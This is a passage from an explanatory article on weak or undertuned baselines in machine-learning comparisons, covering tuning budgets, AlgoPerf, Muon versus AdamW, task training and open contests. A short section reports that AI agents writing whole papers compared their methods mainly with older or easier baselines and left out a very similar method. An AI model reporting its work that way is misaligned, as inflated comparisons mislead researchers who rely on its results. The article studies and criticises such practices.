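Other surveys count missing documentation, which is weaker evidence because some researchers may have tuned their baselines carefully without saying so. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) reports that 78% of papers in its field didn't report how they tuned their baselines, and that none gave the baselines' best settings. Working code doesn't prove that a baseline is strong, because rerunning it can exactly reproduce a badly configured baseline's score, as *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) points out. A hyperparameter search doesn't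 prove it either, since the search can miss the best settings.

### Why baselines get less care

The main evidence for a new method usually comes from the paper that introduces it. Dahl and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, because the researchers who propose the method also choose and run the baselines. They argue that comparisons can go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. A team might pick a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method without checking whether it suits the baseline. Or it might test on a task where overfitting is the main danger without regularizing the baseline enough.

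The compute needed for tuning adds to the problem. Trying 50 configurations on each of five datasets takes 250 runs for the new method and 2,500 for ten baselines. Copying a published score or reusing old settings takes far less compute, but it preserves any earlier mistake. One paper that Shehzad and colleagues examined took the "optimal" settings for three baselines from a previous paper by the same researchers. That earlier paper had never tuned the embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each user or item. Another team fixed this size at 64 for every model "for a fair comparison", although the best size can differ between models.

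Researchers may also not know that a better score exists. Ritzert found fewer outdated scores on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, which maintains a leaderboard of the best results. The leaderboard is a plausible reason, but these datasets also differ from the others in other ways.

Publication then favors the weakest comparisons. Dahl and colleagues observe that careless experiments take the least effort and tend to give the most impressive results. Suppose that 100 teams each test a new method that is exactly as good as its baseline. Half make careful comparisons, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 point, and half make careless ones, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If teams publish only when the new method leads by more than 2 points, about 1 careful team and 13 careless ones will publish. Over 90% of the published gains will come from careless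 work, even though no team favors its own method.

The fluid-equation studies fit this account, since the articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavorable comparisons. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 80% mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Only 8% mentioned them in a sample of 60 articles about a type of neural solver known to be slower than standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim attribute these problems to the rewards for publishing positive results and to a lack of expertise, because choosing the fastest numerical method for an equation can be hard even for specialists.

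Later retests correct some of these errors, but other people have to do the work of disproving the claims. Dahl and colleagues prefer a shared competition in which each team tunes its own method under common rules.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now make tuning extremely unequal by running hundreds of experiments on their own while the baseline stays as published. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average, mostly through standard engineering such as changing learning rates or using larger networks.

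Half of the 20 published models used fixed, untuned hyperparameters. To test whether tuning explained the gains, the team repeated six of the tasks and let the agent change only the hyperparameters.

| Task | Published model already tuned? | Gain from tuning alone | Gain with any change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying astronomical events | Yes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Predicting DNA activity | No | 2.7% | 6.1% |
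| Cleaning dark-matter signals | No | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Properties of chemical mixtures | Yes | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Analyzing images of Mars | Yes | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| Electric power flow | Yes | 4.6% | 47.9% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that tuning accounts for only a small part of the agent's gains. That holds for the three largest gains, but all three came from models that were already tuned. On two untuned models, tuning alone produced nearly half of the gain. Two cases are too few to say how much tuning would have helped the other eight untuned models.

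Some gains also came from extra compute. The published model for forecasting forest carbon trains in 4.5 hours on one GPU, while the agent's version combined 14 models and took about 49 GPU-hours. The agent's version had 14.7% lower error, but this does not show that its method would be better with the same compute budget.

The choice of baseline can also inflate an agent's results. In one of Chen's experiments, an agent rewrote a small GPU program to make it faster. The result was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from. Chen also compared the agent with random changes to the code. On a task where any competent solution soon reaches the hardware's limit, random search found a program as fast as the agent's, though only 3 of its 20 attempts were usable, compared with 11 to 14 for the agent.

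When an agent improves a system step by step, each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next. Sun, Zeng and colleagues tested how often such a process accepts a change that doesn't help (*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, 2026). In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, the program accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 (19%) brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples.

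Lucky changes get accepted partly because of the winner's curse and repeated testing, and partly because later proposals respond to earlier results on the same data. Sun and colleagues' remedy, REUSE, tells the agent only which change was accepted, if any, and then accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. If two of the first nine rounds ended in an acceptance, there are 36 possible pairs of rounds and 64 possible choices of changes for each pair, which makes 2,304 possible sequences. With an overall error limit of 5%, each comparison in round ten gets an error allowance of only about 2 in a billion.

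REUSE accepted about three changes per run, none of them falsely. The final classifiers improved by 7.02 points under REUSE and 7.04 under the simpler rule, so the simpler rule's false acceptances did little harm to the final system in this experiment. They would still mislead anyone who wanted to learn which changes had helped. The experiment covered one dataset and an older model with 7 billion parameters.

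Agents that write whole papers can also choose poor baselines. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds that many such papers compare their method mainly with older or easier baselines. One paper on data cleaning left out ShapleyPipe, a method very similar to its own.

But agents also make good baselines cheaper to build. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable model for each of 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each attempt had 30 minutes of computing time and no GPU. The team scored it as

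(new baseline − trivial rule) / (published model − trivial rule),

where a trivial rule might always predict the most common class. If the trivial rule scores 50%, the published model 90% and the new baseline 88%, the result is 0.95.

The median was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the new baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning model. It did worst on some tasks with raw sequences or molecular structures, falling below 0.5 on six. The study does not count how many of the original papers lacked a strong baseline. The new baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 working programs used PyTorch, a neural-network library.

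## Protocols for a fair comparison

Each of the usual remedies for a weak baseline corrects some faults and leaves others in place, so a careful comparison combines several.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | A win that comes from extra trials | A full search for every baseline | Equal trials may search one method's good settings more thoroughly |
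| Training to convergence | Baselines stopped while still improving | Often many times the usual run | Large runs don't converge, and some models overfit |
| Equal compute, with a schedule fitted to each length | Baselines measured before their learning rate has fallen | A separate run or cooldown for each length | The result holds only for the amounts of compute tested |
| Full training and learning curves | Rankings that depend on one length or one dataset size | A separate run for each dataset size | Points from the middle of a schedule can mislead |
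| Time to a target score | Confusion between speed and final quality | Standard hardware and efficient code for every method | The winner can change with the target |
| One final use of the test set | Scores inflated by choosing on the test data | Data that nobody can use for tuning | Tuning and training length may still be unequal |

An experimenter with few tuning trials can give most of them to the baseline instead of splitting them equally. If the new method still wins, extra tuning can't explain the win.

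Two methods trained for the same number of steps use different amounts of compute if one needs more compute per step. If the new method's steps take 25% longer, the baseline should get 25% more steps, with a learning-rate schedule planned for that longer run.

An experimenter can measure a learning curve with less than twice the compute of one run on the full dataset by training on the full dataset, half of it, a quarter of it and so on, always for the same number of epochs. But the runs on small datasets then get few steps and may be undertrained. Giving every run the same number of steps avoids this, but each point on the curve then takes as much compute as a full run.

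### Doubling the training length

A fair comparison can't always require training to convergence. In the loss formula for language models, doubling the training text reduces the data penalty by only about 22% (1 − 2^(−0.3658)). The billion-parameter model in the earlier example had a penalty of 0.356 after 20 billion tokens. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 17,000 times as much text.

Models can be trained for too long on small datasets. The autoregressive models trained on 100 million tokens performed best after about 50 epochs and then overfitted. An experimenter who trained them until the training loss stopped falling would evaluate them well after their performance had peaked.

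A more workable test is to compare the two methods at the planned training length, then train both again for twice as long and see whether the gap holds. Each run needs a complete schedule and a learning rate suited to its length. If the data repeat, each run also needs suitable regularization, and the experimenter should compare the checkpoints with the best validation scores.

In the invented training curves used earlier, the new method's error approaches 10% quickly, while one baseline's error approaches 10% slowly and another's approaches 9% slowly. Repeated doubling can reveal that the first baseline closes the gap with the new method and the second overtakes it.

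| Epochs | Lead over baseline with floor 10 | Lead over baseline with floor 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.1 points | 14.6 points |
| 40 | 9.8 points | 9.1 points |
| 80 | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 160 | 0.2 points | −0.8 points |

Doubling the training length once shows that the lead at epoch 20 depends on training length, but it takes three doublings to show that the second baseline ends up ahead. An experimenter who can't train until the gap stops changing can still report the range of lengths tested and limit the claim to that range.

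For language models, the gap in loss can shrink even if the speedup stays the same. Suppose a new method always reaches the baseline's loss with 1/s of the data. The gap after D tokens is then

B/D^β × (1 − s^(−β)),

so doubling D multiplies it by 2^(−β), whatever the speedup factor s. With the value of 0.28 that Wen and colleagues fitted for AdamW, a constant speedup would leave 82% of the gap after each doubling. On their 300-million-parameter model, each doubling left only 58% to 73% of Muon's lead, in line with the single-curve estimate that its speedup shrank.

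Chance also affects how much the gap changes. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and each method has k runs at each length, the change in the gap has a standard error of 2σ/√k. With five runs and a σ of 0.5 points, the standard error is about 0.45 points, so a change of less than about 0.9 points could easily be noise.

Running the comparison at both the original training length and twice that length takes three times as much compute as the original comparison if the runs are separate. With a constant learning rate and a 20% cooldown, the two lengths can share training until the shorter run's cooldown begins, which reduces the total to 2.2 times.

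The test can fail if performance dips before it recovers. In the eight-epoch fine-tuning run, an experimenter who started from one epoch would have had to double the number of epochs twice before the instruction-following score passed its starting value.

### AlgoPerf

Researchers who follow a good protocol still choose and run their own baselines. AlgoPerf, a public competition for training algorithms, gives that job to the organizers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, runs it, and Dahl and colleagues designed it. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the first competition, which worked as follows:

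1. The organizers chose eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting clicks on advertisements. Each had a fixed dataset and network, a target score on validation data, and a time limit.
2. Entrants submitted code that controlled the weight updates, the optimizer's starting state, the selection of training examples and the batch size. Only the batch size could be set separately for each task.
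3. Entrants chose between two sets of tuning rules. Under *external tuning*, they submitted one search range for all tasks, the organizers drew five configurations from it, and the fastest to reach the target counted. Under *self-tuning*, each entry got a single run with a time limit three times as long, and any time it spent trying out settings counted as training time.
4. The organizers repeated this procedure five times with different seeds and took the median time.
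5. They also tested each entry on six altered tasks, for example with a different activation function in the network. An entry that failed an altered task lost its score on the original.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* adds that the organizers ran every entry on the same kind of machine, with eight V100 GPUs. To limit conflicts of interest, they barred some entrants, such as the chairs of the group that ran the competition, from winning prize money.

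The final score rewards methods that work on many tasks. Let τ be an entry's time on a task divided by the fastest entry's time. The task contributes (4 − τ)/3 if τ is at most 4, and nothing if τ is larger or the entry misses the target. The score is the average over the eight tasks. An entry that is fastest on two tasks, takes 1.5 times the fastest time on four and misses the target on two scores 0.67. An entry that reaches all eight targets in twice the fastest time also scores 0.67.

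Ten teams submitted 18 entries. The baseline for external tuning was NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, which Dahl and colleagues had prepared with experiments that included tens of thousands of tuning trials. Five entries beat it. The winner, a version of the matrix-based optimizer Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average, although it was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks.

Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline under self-tuning, and it was about 8% faster. It averages the weights during training instead of decaying the learning rate on a planned schedule.

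These averages are less reliable than the rankings. They count an entry that missed a target as having reached it exactly at the time limit, which can understate the failure. One entry that got a valid time on only four of the eight tasks still ranked third by average speedup. The rankings were fairly stable. When Kasimbeg and colleagues left out one task at a time, the winners changed in only one case.

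Measuring in hours took a lot of engineering. Entrants could use either of two common programming frameworks, PyTorch or JAX, whose speeds initially differed by as much as 60%. The organizers reduced most of these differences to 12% or less. On one speech task, PyTorch had been twice as fast as JAX because it used a more efficient version of a single network layer.

The rules also don't count all tuning. Entrants knew the eight tasks in advance and could use as much computing time as they liked to find a good search range. The altered tasks discourage this, but the organizers concluded that the drawbacks of these tasks outweighed the benefits and proposed dropping them.

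*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later round, published in October 2026. That round added a language model as a ninth task and compared 13 self-tuning entries, each using one configuration for all nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first and reached six of the nine targets.

The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix but in effect a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradient. The entry was set to phase in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were planned for only about 8,000 to 113,000. A version that did use the slower average came twelfth. Anyone who had not read the code would probably have taken the second-place result as evidence for AdEMAMix.

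A ranking by time can depend strongly on the target. Muon came sixth, but it moved to first when the organizers made every target 12% easier. The same percentage can be a small change on one task and a huge one on another. With targets 10% easier, a baseline needed about 75% of its original time on the language model but only 5% on advertising clicks.

The winner also depended on the amount of tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers and scored them by how far inside the time limit they reached the targets, extrapolating some of the times. Muon led NAdamW by 1.97 to 1.51 when each task used its own best configuration, but NAdamW led by 0.99 to 0.93 when a single configuration was used for all nine tasks.

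### Muon and AdamW under three budgets

*When Does Muon Actually Win?*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares two optimizers on a single GPU with equal data, equal time and equal numbers of tuning trials.

The four tasks are small. Two train language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters on web text for 5,000 steps. The other two train a vision transformer with 2.7 million parameters for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One uses a balanced training set, and the other uses an unbalanced one in which the largest class has 450 images and the smallest has four.

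For each task, the researchers tried 23 configurations of each optimizer in runs one-fifth as long as the final ones. They kept each optimizer's configuration with the lowest validation loss, averaged over the whole run. They then trained the two chosen configurations in full with five seeds. For each seed, both optimizers used the same initial weights and data order, which removed differences due to an easy start or a lucky order. Finally, the researchers froze all their choices and analyses and evaluated the models on the test set once.

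The table shows how Muon's loss compared with AdamW's.

| Task | Average loss, equal data | Average loss, equal time | Final loss, equal time | Test loss, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million | 3.3% lower | 7.0% higher | 3.6% higher | 4.8% lower |
| Language, 33.6 million | 4.5% lower | 3.4% higher | 0.7% higher | 7.0% lower |
| Images, balanced | 17.0% lower | 19.7% lower | 39.7% lower | 11.5% lower |
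| Images, unbalanced | 22.4% lower | 22.3% lower | 41.1% lower | 26.0% lower |

With equal data, Muon won on every task and had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, AdamW won on language. But the difference in final loss on the larger language model is too small to be sure of, because its 95% interval runs from 1.6% better for AdamW to 0.2% better for Muon.

In this implementation, the optimizer's own calculations took 56–70% of the training time with Muon and 6–9% with AdamW. On the larger language model, Muon processed data at 47% of AdamW's speed. To reach the same loss in the same time as AdamW, it would have to use only 47% as much data, a speedup factor of about 2.1× (1/0.47). On the smaller language model, the factor would have to be about 2.7×.

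The equal-time comparison puts Muon at a disadvantage because it ends when AdamW finishes its run. By then, Muon had completed only 38% and 47% of its steps on the two language models, and its cosine schedule still had the learning rate above 60% of its peak. AdamW's lead on language may therefore come partly from Muon's unfinished schedule. A fairer test would shorten Muon's schedule to about 1,900 and 2,300 steps, so that it ends when AdamW's does.

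To measure how much tuning each optimizer needs, the researchers drew configurations at random from the 23 they had tried. They calculated how far, on average, the best of those drawn fell short of the best of all 23.

| Configurations drawn | Muon's expected shortfall | AdamW's expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.66% | 7.52% |
| 5 | 1.69% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.09% |

Each shortfall is relative to the optimizer's own best result, so the table does not show which optimizer has the lower loss. Suppose tuned AdamW has a loss of 100 and tuned Muon has 83, roughly the difference on the balanced images. With one random configuration each and these average shortfalls, AdamW would have a loss of about 108 and Muon about 94, so Muon would still be better. If tuned Muon had a loss of 96 instead, closer to the language results, one random configuration would give it about 109, and AdamW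 would be better.

Optimizers given the same number of configurations can also have their settings covered unequally. Muon leaves some weights to AdamW, which adds a separate learning rate to tune. This rate was 0.0003 in the chosen configurations on every task, whereas plain AdamW did best at 0.001 on the smaller language model. Muon may therefore have had room to improve. The researchers also added configurations in two stages after seeing earlier results, so the random draws reflect the finished set rather than a search run from scratch.

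The search used one seed and short runs, and the best settings may differ at full length. The equal-time result also depends on the hardware, the code and the small batches of 4,096 tokens. With larger batches, an optimizer's calculations usually take a smaller share of each step. The researchers say their timings do not apply to large models.

### Equal task training

A comparison between finished language models can be unfair because their developers prepared them differently for the test. Some developers include exam-style questions in pretraining or choose training text by how much it improves benchmark scores. An older model without this preparation may score low mainly because it is unfamiliar with that kind of question.

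Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. They examined 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and described each model's accuracy as

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r, and α is how fast it rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

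Before fine-tuning, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned for three epochs, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, none of them from the tests themselves. Afterwards, the lead was 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

To check the method, the team created a false advantage and tried to remove it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 and 22.3 points ahead of the originals on the two benchmarks. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

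Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. The mathematics data contain 200 million tokens, so three epochs add only 0.03% to the training of a model that has seen 2 trillion. But it requires access to the weights, which rules out many commercial models. A shared fine-tuning recipe could also favor one group of models, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the hyperparameters and found no sign of this.

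Testing models after equal training on the task measures what they can do with the same preparation. Someone who wants to use a model as released should compare the released versions, and in that comparison the newer models' lead is real.

### Open baseline contests

Another way to get a strong baseline is to let anyone improve it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), they can change almost anything except the training text. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

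The early records show how this protects against a weak baseline. The first run took 45 minutes. The second record took 31.4 minutes, using a tuned learning rate and a newer way of encoding word positions. The third introduced Muon and took 24.9 minutes. The Muon run was 1.8 times as fast as the original run, but only 1.26 times as fast as the improved baseline.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which together cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast as the first run. A METR researcher sorted the records by how original the ideas were, with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate changes, such as new settings or updated software, multiplied the speed by about 21, and deeper ideas multiplied it by only about 1.5. The sorting is a matter of judgment, but it suggests how much ordinary work can improve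 a neglected baseline.

Contests have limitations too. The speedrun's record history leaves out ideas that failed, and it mixes changes to the network, the optimizer and the code, so the total improvement is weak evidence about any one change. All entrants also target the same small model and validation set. Jordan acknowledges that some of the techniques probably won't work at larger scale, but reports that an early version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched an existing GPT-2 replication on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576.

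A newer track of the contest isolates the optimizer by fixing the network and the data, and it counts steps instead of minutes. *Leaderboard*, a participants' log, lists the baselines from April 2026. AdamW needed 5,625 steps and Muon needed 3,600. Raising Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a quarter reduced its total to 3,500.

By mid-May, the best human entry needed 2,990 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents reached 2,930 after about 10,000 runs. That is 1.9 times as fast as the AdamW baseline but only 1.2 times as fast as the better Muon baseline. An open contest improves only the methods people choose to work on, and most entries build on Muon. AdamW has therefore probably had much less tuning, so the 1.9 figure likely overstates the advantage.

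The agents also made familiar mistakes. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and one stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents gave up on some promising methods as a result.

In *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI credits some of the strongest results in another open contest to careful tuning of existing components.

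### Cheaper tests for narrower claims

Small research groups can't run anything like AlgoPerf for each paper. Scoring one externally tuned entry took 350 training runs (14 tasks with five configurations each, repeated five times) and, on average, about 3,469 hours on an eight-GPU machine, or nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. But AlgoPerf tests whether a method is faster across many kinds of task, and few papers need to claim that much.

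The Muon benchmark took far less compute. At the reported training speeds, the searches and final runs for both optimizers add up to about 19 hours on one GPU, not counting validation or the side experiments. That was enough to show that Muon learns more from the same data in four small tasks, which is the benchmark's only claim.

Suppose a group tries 10 configurations of each of two methods, then repeats each method's best configuration with five new seeds. For the test at double length, it tries three learning rates for each method and again repeats the best with five seeds. The table measures compute in training runs of the original length.

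| Claim | Cost |
|---|---|
| Better on this task at this training length | 30 |
| Still better at twice the length | 62 |
| The same result on eight tasks | 496 |

A group that has the resources for only the first row can still publish a useful result if it states the task, training length and tuning budget along with the claim. It can also save compute by using a smaller model, as long as it doesn't assume that the ranking will hold for larger ones.

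To show that a published baseline was undertrained, a researcher only has to train that baseline for longer, as with Monte Carlo dropout. The researcher needs to rerun the new method only if they also want to say which method is better.

### A checklist

For authors:

- Say whether the new method is better at a fixed budget, faster to a target, or better however long both train.
- Tune the baseline for the dataset, model size and training length you use.
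- Report the number of trials and the search range for each method, and widen any range whose best value lies at its edge.
- Compare only runs that have finished their learning-rate schedules.
- Double the training length and report what happens to the gap.
- Repeat the final runs with new seeds and report the variation.
- If one method's steps cost more, compare the methods at equal time as well as equal data.
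- Fix every choice before using the test set, and use it once.

For readers:

- Has the same baseline scored higher in another paper?
- Where did its settings come from, and did they suit this much data and training?
- Was it still improving when its run ended?
- Is the lead larger than the variation between seeds, and larger than what tuning alone usually gains?
- Does the abstract claim more than the experiments tested?
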